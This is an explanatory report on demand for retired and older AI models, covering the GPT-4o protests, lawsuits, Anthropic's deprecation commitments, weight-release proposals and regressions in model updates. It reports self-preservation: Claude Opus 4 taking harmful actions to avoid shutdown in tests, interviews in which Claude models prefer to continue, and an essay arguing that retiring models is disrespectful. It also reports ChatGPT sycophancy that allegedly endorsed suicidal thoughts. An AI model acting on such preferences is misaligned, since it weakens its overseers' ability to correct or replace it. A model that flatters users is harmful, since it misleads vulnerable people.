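Keeman and Keeman's experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. The system prompt told all three models to "be warm", so the experiment did not test how warm they are without that instruction. Nearly every empathy score was close to 9, which left little room for a warmer model to score higher. The criteria also did not cover humour, playfulness or the rhythm of a reply, which may be much of what people mean by warmth.

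The study also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that most of the first protesters were complaining about. It identifies the older model only as GPT-4o, and Wu points out that OpenAI's last dated copy of that model is from November 2024. So the test may have used an earlier GPT-4o than the one users missed.

No human checked the scores. AI judges have known biases, and apologetic wording in particular can sway them. The scoring system is also a product of Michael Keeman's own company. The judgments of Surge AI's human evaluators are better evidence of whether people felt a difference. The clinical test is more useful on crisis detection, where the gap is larger and a user's impression is a poor guide.

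Keeman and Keeman also suggest why GPT-4o felt more caring. They argue that its replies varied more in quality and that people remember the best moments, so a few unusually perceptive replies may have shaped how users saw the model. But GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, yet few users became devoted to o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman answer that few people ever chatted with it. That may be true, but the researchers did not ask any users what they remembered.

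### The lawsuits

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over harms they blame on ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve of these cases into one proceeding in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They also allege that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design". Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which comes from the plaintiffs' side, says they all claim that GPT-4o is a defective product.

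The request to group the cases discussed eight of them, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. This was still in dispute on 1 December 2026, when Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 grouped cases. In the case it describes, a father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son, who began expressing suicidal thoughts to it in late March 2026. GPT-4o had left the app the month before, so if the allegation is true, a later model failed in much the same way.

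Other cases fall outside this group. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits, which mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also argue the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. None of these reports mentions a trial date or a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

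Even if the plaintiffs win, their cases will establish only what went wrong in particular conversations, not how often GPT-4o harmed people or whether its successors do so less.

### A fault corrected, or a quality lost

Some people at OpenAI saw the demand for GPT-4o as demand for a less aligned model, meaning one that worked against its users' interests. Wu records a November 2025 post in which a member of the company's technical staff called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. On this view, the protesters wanted back a fault that the newer models had corrected.

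The evidence on sycophancy and crisis detection supports this up to a point. It explains why some people complained that newer models no longer took their side or validated them. It also explains how people could campaign sincerely for a model that may have been bad for some of them, since they would have felt its support without noticing when it missed signs of a crisis.

It doesn't explain the complaints from novelists, or from people who came to vent and got bullet points. It also doesn't explain the complaint of a Reddit user, quoted by VentureBeat, who had been talking to GPT-4.5, another model OpenAI removed. This user had been getting a friendly paragraph and now got a single sentence of "cut-and-dry corporate bs". Curt replies aren't more honest than friendly ones, and making a model worse at inventing characters doesn't make anyone safer.

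The other interpretation is that OpenAI removed warmth and creativity along with the flattery, and that users had good reason to miss them. This explains the complaints about robotic tone. It also fits the choices of Surge AI's evaluators, who weren't part of any campaign and still chose GPT-4o about half the time. Writers' complaints fit too, although they are based on the writers' own accounts.

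Some protesters also felt that the newer models were less open with them. The clinical test provides little support for this, since GPT-5-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to give advice. The complaint more likely arose because OpenAI routed sensitive conversations to other models.

The second reading depends on whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic, and it seems that one can. Evaluators found no sycophancy in 91% of GPT-4o's replies. VentureBeat reported that within two weeks of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI promised to make the model "warmer and friendlier" and added four preset personalities, all of which OpenAI said met its standard on sycophancy. If OpenAI was right, GPT-5 had not needed to be so cold. OpenAI had also conceded in April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

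The second reading is more convincing for ordinary conversation and creative work. People can judge for themselves whether a chatbot is good company or helps with a plot, and many judged that GPT-4o was better. The first reading is more convincing for people in a crisis or developing a delusion. They are a small share of users, but they have the most to lose and are the least able to tell whether the model is helping them.

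## Keeping retired models available

People who prefer an older model can keep using it only while a company runs it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all retire models. Anthropic has made the most concessions to people who object, and still offers subscribers one model it has officially retired.

### Why companies retire models

A model can answer quickly only if its weights are loaded into the memory of expensive chips, and chips holding one model can't serve requests for another. Even a model with few users therefore needs its own machines and engineers to maintain them. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

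Tessera and Janus founded Anima Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI models and campaigns to preserve them. In *On Deprecations* (2025), they argue that keeping old models available would cost companies little. As demand for a model falls, they say, a company can run it on fewer machines. Customers could also pay in advance for dedicated machines, as Amazon's cloud service already allows. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.6, it was still more popular than several newer models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

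The OpenRouter figures suggest that some people still wanted the model when Anthropic retired it. They don't show that keeping it would have been cheap, because OpenRouter carries only part of Anthropic's traffic and Anthropic might earn more by using scarce chips to run a newer model. Prepaid machines address the cost problem better, but they suit a business much more than someone with a $20 subscription.

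Companies also give safety as a reason for retiring models. Anthropic says it retires older models as "safer and more capable models launch". Tessera and Janus reply that people planning cyberattacks or weapons want the most capable model, and that unrestricted models are already free to download. That is a fair answer for those dangers, but even a less capable chatbot can do harm by missing the signs that a teenager is suicidal. Still, safety can't have been decisive in every case, since OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers for months after removing it from ChatGPT.

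### Anthropic's commitments and Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic published its commitments in November 2025. It conceded that retiring a model has downsides for researchers as well as users. It also said that models might have interests of their own, and reported that some had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its public models and of any future model that its own staff use heavily. It also interviews each model before retirement about its development and use, and records any preferences that appear in the answers, but it does not promise to act on them.

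In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its own retirement were generally neutral and included a request for more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic responded with a help page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which advises people to try newer models as soon as the company announces a retirement and compare them on the conversations that matter most. It also suggests turning on memory so that the new model can learn their preferences. This advice is useful to people whose routines depend on the old model, but it doesn't restore access for those who want it back.

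Stored weights don't help that person either unless somebody runs them. Users lose access to a model long before anyone destroys it. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that some retired models keep running behind the scenes.

The exception is Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that everyone with a paid claude.ai subscription can still use it. Developers can apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant "liberally". Anthropic named no end date. Free users don't have access, as was also the case when OpenAI restored GPT-4o.

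Anthropic chose to keep Claude 3 Opus available largely because of its character. The company describes the model as sensitive, playful, "prone to philosophical monologues", and popular with both staff and users. People gave similar reasons for wanting GPT-4o. Some Anthropic staff were fond of Claude 3 Opus even though they had stronger models available, so people with better options can also value an old model's manner. Anthropic had other reasons too, including researchers' interest in the model.

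Anthropic has not promised the same arrangement for other models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes it as an exception. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and its listed status for both means that requests to them fail. Users can therefore keep a retired model only if the company also values it enough to keep it available.

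Even so, the blogger Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitments "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". He added that the company still needed a practical way to give people some access to older models.

### Shorter lives at OpenAI, and a plea to Google

OpenAI's legacy menu gives people time to move to another model, but that time has become short. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, apart from its brief removal in August 2025, while GPT-5.5 was there for less than six. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and withdrew it from every ChatGPT plan on 14 October, according to Дорошенко in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*.

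OpenAI recommended that GPT-5.5's users move to GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July, as Stan reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). But GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December, so someone who stayed with GPT-5.5 until its last day will have ten weeks with its replacement.

OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, whose friendly manner also had admirers, in June 2026 after 30 days' notice. The news that GPT-5.6 would be retired drew a larger reaction. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans found its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior and called the change "painful". Qué! reported in *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) that users were protesting on X about losing their favourite model.

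*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks the company to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online. It argues that nothing else matches the model's reasoning, creative depth and style of interaction, and it accuses Google of repeating what OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Someone who replied agreed that people need notice and time to move, then pointed to a feedback form. One post is little evidence of how many people want the model, but it shows that the argument made for GPT-4o has spread to Google's customers.

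### When users mourn the replacement

People protested in August 2025 because GPT-5 had replaced a model they liked, and again in November 2026 because OpenAI was retiring a later model in the GPT-5 series. One reading is that users become loyal to whatever model they have, and that the original complaints about GPT-5's quality were only about change.

That reading goes too far. GPT-5.6 was a different model from the GPT-5 of August 2025, and OpenAI had worked on the personality of the series in between, so people could have been right to dislike the first version and miss the later one. The two complaints may also have come from different people. ChatGPT has so many users that any replacement will disappoint thousands of them, even if most think it is better, and reports based on posts from X can't show whether anyone who resented GPT-5 now misses GPT-5.6.

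Still, the repeated protests weaken the quality explanation. If every protest meant that the new model was worse to talk to, OpenAI would have made ChatGPT worse to talk to at each step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2. That is possible, but familiarity with the old model more likely explains some of the complaints each time. Protest at a retirement is therefore weak evidence that the replacement is worse, unless blind comparisons also favor the retired model.

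How long a protest lasts is a better guide to whether habit explains it, because habit should fade once people get used to another model. The GPT-4o campaign was still active in October 2026, eight months after the model left ChatGPT, so habit is a poor explanation for the people still campaigning. It is too early to tell with GPT-5.6. If hardly anyone is asking for it by the summer of 2027, habit will look like the main cause of the November complaints.

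### The proposal to release GPT-4o's weights

By October 2026, some of GPT-4o's supporters were no longer asking OpenAI to run it. On 7 October, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI set up an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence (凤凰网, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). BlueBeba did not ask for training data, training methods or internal tools, and compared the proposal to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

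Others had already asked for something similar. A petition in February requested the weights and the network's design for non-commercial research. In July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. That version predates the update that made the model more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If OpenAI would not release the weights, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete them. 凤凰网 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

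If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, keeping the model available would cost the company almost nothing, because other people would supply the computers. Access would also be permanent, since no company could retire a model that thousands of people had copied. BlueBeba sees a tension in OpenAI retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

Most users would still depend on a paid hosting service, because few people own a computer that could run a model of this kind. The Apache licence would allow such services, but the non-commercial licence in the February petition would not. Under the Apache licence, users could at least switch hosts if theirs closed or changed the model.

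It isn't clear that many people want the weights. By 11 October the February petition had 472 signatures, while an older one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930. The older petition had a ten-month head start and much more publicity, but a ratio of about fifty to one suggests that most supporters want a service they can open and use.

One objection to releasing the weights is that anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's other protections, such as sending sensitive conversations to a different model, run on its own servers and would not come with the download. The coalition answers that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action in its 2024 safety report. That is a reasonable answer about weapons and hacking, especially now that stronger open models exist, but it doesn't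 address the lawsuits against OpenAI, which allege harms from long conversations with vulnerable people.

OpenAI would also lose the power to correct faults. It was able to undo the April 2025 update within days because it controlled every copy in use. Once the weights are public, a host can repair its own copy but can't make anyone else do the same. Compromise is hard because many supporters want the weights so that OpenAI can never change the model again. A model that can't be corrected does little harm to a writer who likes GPT-4o's prose, but it is dangerous for someone who is becoming delusional.

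Publishing GPT-4o's weights could also expose trade secrets. The comparison with a dish and its recipe understates this problem, because nobody can run the weights without knowing the architecture, which OpenAI has kept private, and competitors could examine both. Secrets from 2024 lose value every year, but outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4o's design survives in the models OpenAI sells now. Zvi, who welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, thought publishing them was not a viable option.

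The lawsuits probably give OpenAI another reason to refuse, since releasing GPT-4o as a file anyone can download would be hard to reconcile with its defence that ChatGPT is a service.

Tessera and Janus suggest that an independent foundation could keep the weights private and run the old models for the public. This avoids several of these problems. The foundation could leave safeguards in place, repair faults and take over some of the legal risk. Users would have to trust it as they once had to trust OpenAI, and it could run out of money. But for people who mainly want to keep talking to GPT-4o, this looks more useful than model weights they can't run.

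### Concern for the model itself

Some opponents of retirement worry about the models as well as their users. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are averse to their own retirement, so retiring them is disrespectful. She also thinks the practice makes it harder to give future models aims that fit with human interests. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, but it is unfinished and the lab's founders did not review it.

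Tessera and Janus explain how that could happen. Developers train new models on text that includes accounts of how companies treated earlier ones. A model that learns that companies discard even well-behaved models may become less cooperative. If developers respond by training models not to express any wish to continue, the wish may persist where researchers can't see it. Tessera and Janus argue that since nobody knows whether this will happen, companies shouldn't take a step that they can't fully reverse and can easily avoid.

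The main evidence is *Still Alive*, a collection of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. Three other AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, conducted the interviews, varying their tone and how much they disclosed. Anima Labs reports that all the Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, whichever model interviewed them. Starlight quotes a reply in which Claude Opus 4 describes "a tightening" and "a pulling-back" at the thought of ending.

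These replies are weak evidence that Claude actually wants to avoid retirement. Claude learned to write from human text, in which people rarely welcome death, so it might produce such answers whether or not it had anything at stake. The replies also depend heavily on the questions. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about retirement when Anthropic interviewed it, but showed the strongest aversion of any model in *Still Alive*. Tessera and Janus think Anthropic's interview failed to bring out the aversion, but their own interviews could equally have produced it.

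Behaviour in tests is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic reports that in fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid shutdown. This is a safety problem even if the model feels nothing. It is a reason to handle retirement carefully, but Anthropic also treats the behaviour as partly correctable through training.

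The claim about future models has the least support. Starlight accepts that newer Claude models are much less averse to retirement than older ones, even though Anthropic kept retiring models. She suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. That could be true, but if strong and weak aversion both count as evidence of harm, the interviews can't count against the theory. Researchers could test the theory by training two copies of a model on different accounts of how companies treat retired models, then comparing how the copies behave in unrelated safety tests.

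Concern for a model can also lead to different decisions than a user's wish to keep it. Someone who only wants GPT-4o's manner would be satisfied with a perfect imitation, but that would not benefit GPT-4o itself. If a retired model has interests, they matter even when nobody wants to use it. Publishing the weights would please many users, but anyone could then alter the model or run it in ways its defenders would find cruel.

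In its retirement interview, Claude 3 Opus described itself as "at peace with my own retirement" and expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic gave it a newsletter for that purpose. Subscribers also kept access to the model, which met a separate wish of the people who liked talking to it.

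## Developers who stay on a fixed model version

Businesses that build software on a language model also keep using old versions, usually without any affection for them. An insurer that sorts claims with a model wants it to sort tomorrow's claims the way it sorted today's. Its developers may welcome a more capable model, and a new version isn't necessarily more autonomous, but they want to avoid changes they haven't tested.

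### Pinned versions and moving names

Every API request includes the name of a model. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 always refers to the same version of GPT-4o, while chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whichever version OpenAI was using in ChatGPT at the time. The replies from a program that used chatgpt-4o-latest could therefore change overnight, even though nobody had edited the program.

Developers who use a model name that moves to newer versions get improvements without any work, but they may also get a new fault. Pinning a version lets them keep a model whose faults they already know, but only until the provider retires it. Anthropic warns that deprecated models are likely to be less reliable than active ones, so the service can get worse even while the weights stay the same.

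Pinning also depends on the company making a dated copy, and Wu records that OpenAI never made one of the last GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI offered the version then in ChatGPT as chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model, but it had not done so when Wu's paper came out in 2026. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The newest fixed copy is from November 2024, so people who now use the API to get GPT-4o back are using an earlier model than the one they lost.

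A fixed version of a model with public weights can still behave differently from one host to another. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared companies that host such models and found differences in speed, how much text each host accepts and how it reports errors. Changing hosts can therefore break a developer's program even if the model stays the same.

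### What can break

Developers write their instructions and code around how one model responds. For example, a program might ask for the date and amount on an invoice in a fixed layout. If a new model adds a friendly sentence before the data, the program may fail to read the reply, even if the date and amount are right. Longer replies also cost more, because companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A new model may also refuse requests that the old one answered, such as a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose.

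Changing models can also break tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a database search or an order, and the program carries it out. If the new model labels one field differently, the search fails. If it repeats a call that the old model made once, the customer may get two orders.

Prompts written for an old model can also cause trouble with a new one. A developer whose model gave very short answers may have added an instruction to explain every step. A new model that already explains its answers might respond to the same instruction by writing too much.

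Developers usually notice these failures quickly because the program stops or the output looks odd, but a wrong answer in the right format is much harder to notice.

### How a better model can make worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may make worse decisions with the more accurate system.

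The researchers tested the idea with an online game. Paid players judged 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted the advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead get a guaranteed correct answer by giving up any gain on that object. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so players made money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

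Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some players. Some of them got a version that made no new mistakes, for example one that now failed only on small blue squares, and they did better than players whose AI stayed the same. Others got a version that failed on new kinds of object, and they did worse than players with the old AI, even though their AI was more accurate.

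Results stabilized again as players learned the new pattern, so an update like this may do only temporary harm. But the players learned immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a patient came back, and would take much longer to adjust. On the other hand, the game's AI failed according to a simple rule. Language models' failures seldom follow one, so their users have probably learned less about where they fail, which leaves less for an update to invalidate.

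### A worked example

Suppose an old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the 100 where it fails. If a check always catches an error, the user catches every error by checking only those 100 cases.

A new model fixes 70 of the old model's 100 errors but makes 30 new ones among the 900 cases that the user trusts, so it is right on 940 of the 1,000 cases. If the user keeps checking only the familiar 100, they catch the 30 errors that remain there and miss the 30 new ones. They also check 70 answers that are now right. The user's finished work contains 30 more errors than before, even though the model makes 40 fewer.

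The game's payments give a rough idea of what this is worth. Users earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for a case they check.

| | Model's errors | Cases checked | Errors missed | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 100 | 0 | $36.00 |
| New model, old habits | 60 | 100 | 30 | $30.00 |
| New model after retesting | 60 | 60 | 0 | $37.60 |

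To retest, the user runs the new model on the same 1,000 cases and compares its answers with the correct ones. This reveals the 30 new errors. If they have something in common, such as involving elderly patients, the user can learn to check those cases and stop checking the 70 that the new model gets right. The user then catches every error with 40 fewer checks than with the old model.

The work of retesting depends mostly on whether the user has kept the correct answers. If so, and the answers are numbers or categories, a computer can compare them, and the user pays only for 1,000 requests. If a person has to work out every answer again, retesting takes 1,000 checks to save 40 in every later 1,000 cases. The user would recover that effort only after 25,000 cases, and the company may have retired the new model too by then.

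A smaller test takes less work but can miss the problem. A random sample of 100 cases would contain three of the new errors on average, and about one such sample in 20 would contain none. Even three examples may be too few to show what the errors have in common.

Sometimes there is no pattern to find, so the user has to either accept the 30 new errors or check everything. At the game's rates, they could earn at most $32.80 with the new model and $36 with the old one. In that case, keeping the old model is the right decision, even though the new one is more accurate.

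None of this applies to users who never check the output, because upgrading cuts their errors from 100 to 60. The argument for staying is strongest for users who know the old model well or whose software checks for its usual mistakes.

### New errors in language models

Real updates can closely resemble this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small models with public weights. Qwen2.5 correctly answered 1,196 of 1,319 school maths problems. Its successor, Qwen3, scored 3.1 percentage points higher but got 31 of those 1,196 wrong, so it must have fixed about 70 of Qwen2.5's errors.

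In one of these problems, a woman teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. The old model correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes instead of 33, as if she taught the five weekday classes on only one day a week.

The share of right answers that turned wrong was often much higher. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but lost 29% of the answers that Qwen2.5 had got right. The losses were concentrated where Qwen2.5 had been least confident, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Users can't rely on lucky guesses, so the 29% overstates the harm. Guessing matters much less on the school maths problems, where the old model was right 91% of the time.

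These models are far smaller than the ones most businesses pay for, and Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the rates may be lower for leading models. But researchers have found the same problem in many kinds of language model. According to *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), even very slight changes to training cause it. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that more right answers turn wrong when the new model is only slightly better than the old one. Developers therefore have good reason to skip small updates, which require the most rechecking for the least gain.

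Model companies could reduce the problem during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors that the previous version did not make. This made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy suffered. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors updates to individual users, and *FlipGuard* (2024) describes a method for preventing new errors when retraining a model on human preferences. *MUSCLE* uses a small add-on trained for compatibility.

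A business that only rents a model can't retrain it, but it can send risky cases back to the old version if that version is still available. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases in three tests, and only one showed a clear gain in accuracy. In the others, the old model's mistakes cancelled out the benefit. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, so a business would still have to test this method, even though it was meant to reduce testing.

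### How long customers stay

On OpenRouter, a developer can switch models by changing one piece of text in a request. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. Versions that were among the most capable at launch typically lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks after an initial launch period. A year later, they had about 4% of that share left. Model companies usually announced a version's retirement about 11 months after release, when few OpenRouter customers still depended on it.

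A model version can lose share without losing all its customers. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and nearly all the extra money went to other models. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, median revenue had fallen by only 8%. But the versions also lost share within individual applications at almost the same rate, so the decline did not come only from new applications choosing new models.

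OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* supports this. Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, examined the AI use of more than a thousand customers. GPT-4o was still the most common model in their requests in March 2026, nearly two years after its release, and 22% of the organisations used it.

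These organisations were adding new models faster than they removed old ones, which Datadog treats as a maintenance problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month, while 19% were still using Sonnet 4.5 in March. More than 70% used at least three models. Some teams may have tested the old model and decided to keep it, while others may have forgotten it was running, and the figures don't distinguish between them.

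Old versions also remained popular among users of AI Ping, a service that gives access to models with public weights. In the last quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received 32% of requests to the models that Li and colleagues compared, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that customers stay with a version once it has passed their tests, but did not track individual customers to check this.

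*State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) followed groups of OpenRouter users over time. Most groups left a model quickly, but about 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, think these models were the first to solve a particular problem for their users, who then built their systems around the models. That is plausible, but the data show only that people came back to the model, and they may have been using a newer one as well.

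### Is the old model cheaper?

Staying on an old model rarely saves money, though some customers might stay for that reason. Zhang and colleagues found that companies seldom change a version's list price after release. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, because new models offered more capability for the money. Someone who stays usually pays the original price for a model that is no longer among the best.

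Aubakirova and colleagues calculated what OpenRouter customers paid after discounts for text that a model had already processed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, cost $1.94. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $34. Sonnet 4 handled roughly 2,000 times as much text as GPT-4, but some customers still used GPT-4 for reasons other than price.

Upgrading to a reasoning model can raise a developer's bill even if the price per token stays the same, because reasoning models write many more tokens for the same task. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models had smaller market shares than otherwise similar models, and they suspect that this added cost is why. If an old model already does a simple task well, the saving could be a reason to stay with it.

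Customers do not seem to react strongly to small price differences. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, a model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But cheap models are often weaker, which hides some of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues accounted for capability and found about 7% more use.

A large price gap can eventually lead developers to leave a familiar model, despite the trouble of switching. In mid-2025, models with private weights handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost about six times as much as models with public weights. By July 2026, the private models of the four leading US companies handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but the fall is too large for that difference to explain.

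### Switching cost or a worse model

Most of this demand seems to exist because switching models takes work. Datadog's customers were adopting new models while leaving old ones in place, and they would have had little reason to adopt models they thought were worse. Where switching is easy, as on OpenRouter, most developers move within months.

Leading model versions lost half their share of programming use in nine weeks, faster than in any other use, even though coding tools depend heavily on exact formats and tool calls and so should be among the hardest to move to a new model. Zhang and colleagues point out that coding agents are the largest source of demand in programming, and that they process so much text that a better model repays the cost of switching within weeks. A small business with one working program may never recover that cost.

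A fault in the new models is a more likely explanation in role-play and translation. In role-play, the same loss of share took 29 weeks, and in translation, the leading versions lost no share. Zhang and colleagues had predicted faster declines in both uses, based on the newer models' higher test scores. The slow decline in role-play fits the complaints of fiction writers who preferred GPT-4o. But versions also took longer to become popular in these uses, which would delay any decline.

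Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a month or more later. Aubakirova and colleagues did not ask these users why, but think they had tried other models and found them less suitable. Returning is still better evidence of quality than staying, because someone who returns has to switch twice.

A new model can be better overall and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Developers can't identify these errors from an average score, so they have to retest when they switch. Longer notice before the old model is retired would give them time to find the new errors, and a list of the kinds of cases where the new version does worse would save them much of the work.

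## Programmers who limit what coding agents may do

Programmers adopt new models faster than almost any other group of customers. Many also restrict what those models may do on their computers, so they want more capability and less autonomy.

### From completing a line to acting freely

Language models entered programming in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, which suggested the rest of a line as the programmer typed. From 2022 people could ask ChatGPT about their code. In 2024, according to Huang and colleagues, Devin became the first well-known agent to work through a whole task, reading files, making changes, running tests and fixing errors. Current tools offer all three ways of working, and a programmer can choose one for each task.

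| Setting | What the tool does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next words or lines | Accepts them or keeps typing |
| Questions only | Explains code and suggests changes in a chat | Makes any changes by hand |
| Planning | Reads the project and proposes steps | Approves, edits or rejects the plan |
| Approval of each step | Requests permission to edit a file or run a command | Says yes or no each time |
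| Acting freely | Carries out the whole task | Interrupts if necessary and checks the result |

Code completion and step-by-step approval rank the same on the ten-step scale of automation, because in both the tool acts only after the person agrees. But approving a single command can erase a disk, a far greater risk than accepting half a line of code. Autonomy therefore also depends on how much each approval covers. Two of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let it carry out more than six steps at a time.

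In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions, and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval if that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar mode called Auto-review and another, called Full Access, that has no such check.

### Strong models with little autonomy

One of the observed developers, with 20 years of experience, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 within weeks of its release to debug a company's testing software, giving it an average of 1.4 steps per prompt and reading every change. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 only to explain how an unfamiliar program fitted together, and wrote all the code himself. When the agent made an unrequested change to a file he was editing, he remarked, "well, that's not nice". Thirteen 45-minute sessions can't show how common such habits are, but they show that people choose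 a model and its autonomy separately.

Programmers also objected in early 2026 when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that two of its models did before answering. The company reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather have the higher intelligence by default and turn it down themselves for simple tasks.

### What experienced developers delegate

In Huang and colleagues' survey, 99 developers described in their own words which tasks suited agents and which did not. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each kind of task.

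| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

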